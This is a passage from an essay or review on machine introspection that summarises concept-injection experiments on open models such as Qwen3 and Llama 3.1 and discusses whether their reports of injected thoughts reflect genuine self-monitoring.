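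*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) supports that narrower reading. The researchers injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent responses, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is.

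Some of the yes answers seem to have a cause other than detection. At many layers, injecting a concept into Qwen made it as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where this problem was small, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of those reports reflect real detection.

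Singh and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation of the detection. On some trials they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a word such as "olives" and had to bring it up constantly. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could report only an injection or nothing, they often reported an injection on these trials. When they could also report a manipulated prompt, they still didn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections, and neither did Gemma-3-27B. The models may therefore have been reacting to anything strange, including strange text.

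This is weaker evidence against self-monitoring than it may seem, because a prompt about being obsessed with olives also changes a model's internal activity. A person can notice a low mood without knowing whether the weather or a virus caused it. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could represent its own states without representing their causes. They claim only that the models' reports do not specifically track interference with their internal activity.

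### Private information without thoughts about thoughts

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition in language models and often use the word for a model that merely reviews and revises its output. Even a large self-advantage would not show that a model represents its own states.

Binder and colleagues pointed out one alternative. A model could predict the second letter of the answer it would give to a question by starting to work out the answer and reading off the letter. Other models can't do this as accurately because they have different weights. But the model needs to consider only the question, just as people can find out whether they expect a war by thinking about armies.

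The signal that Ashuach and colleagues found in factual questions is closer to the processing cues in Proust's account. Lindsey mentions a case study in which a model appeared to use one mechanism to distinguish the people and things it knew about from those it didn't, and a separate one to retrieve facts about them. The first could respond to a name even when the second retrieved nothing, much as a face can seem familiar to someone who can't say whose it is. If a model uses such a signal to decide between answering and saying "I don't know", it is doing something close to procedural monitoring, and it need not represent its memory as a memory to do so. The model may not use the signal, however, even when researchers can read it with a probe.

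Suppose a model has a private sign that retrieval failed, and its probabilities don't already reflect that sign. By the theorem on loss prediction, the sign is also a reason to give "Canberra" a lower probability.

Singh and colleagues apply similar reasoning to injected concepts. Suppose injecting a concept increases the overall strength of activity in some layer, and the model writes "my activations were altered" whenever that strength passes a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on an internal state that no outsider could read from the text. The sentence mentions activations, but the mechanism that produces it could be as simple as a kettle's automatic shut-off.

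Better evidence would be a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that other parts of the model use, for example to make an answer more cautious. Singh and colleagues also recommend separating the signal's cause from what it supposedly represents. Researchers could strengthen the activity without planting a concept, then plant a concept without strengthening the activity. If the model's reports followed the strength in both cases, the model would be detecting strong activity, even if it said it had been altered.
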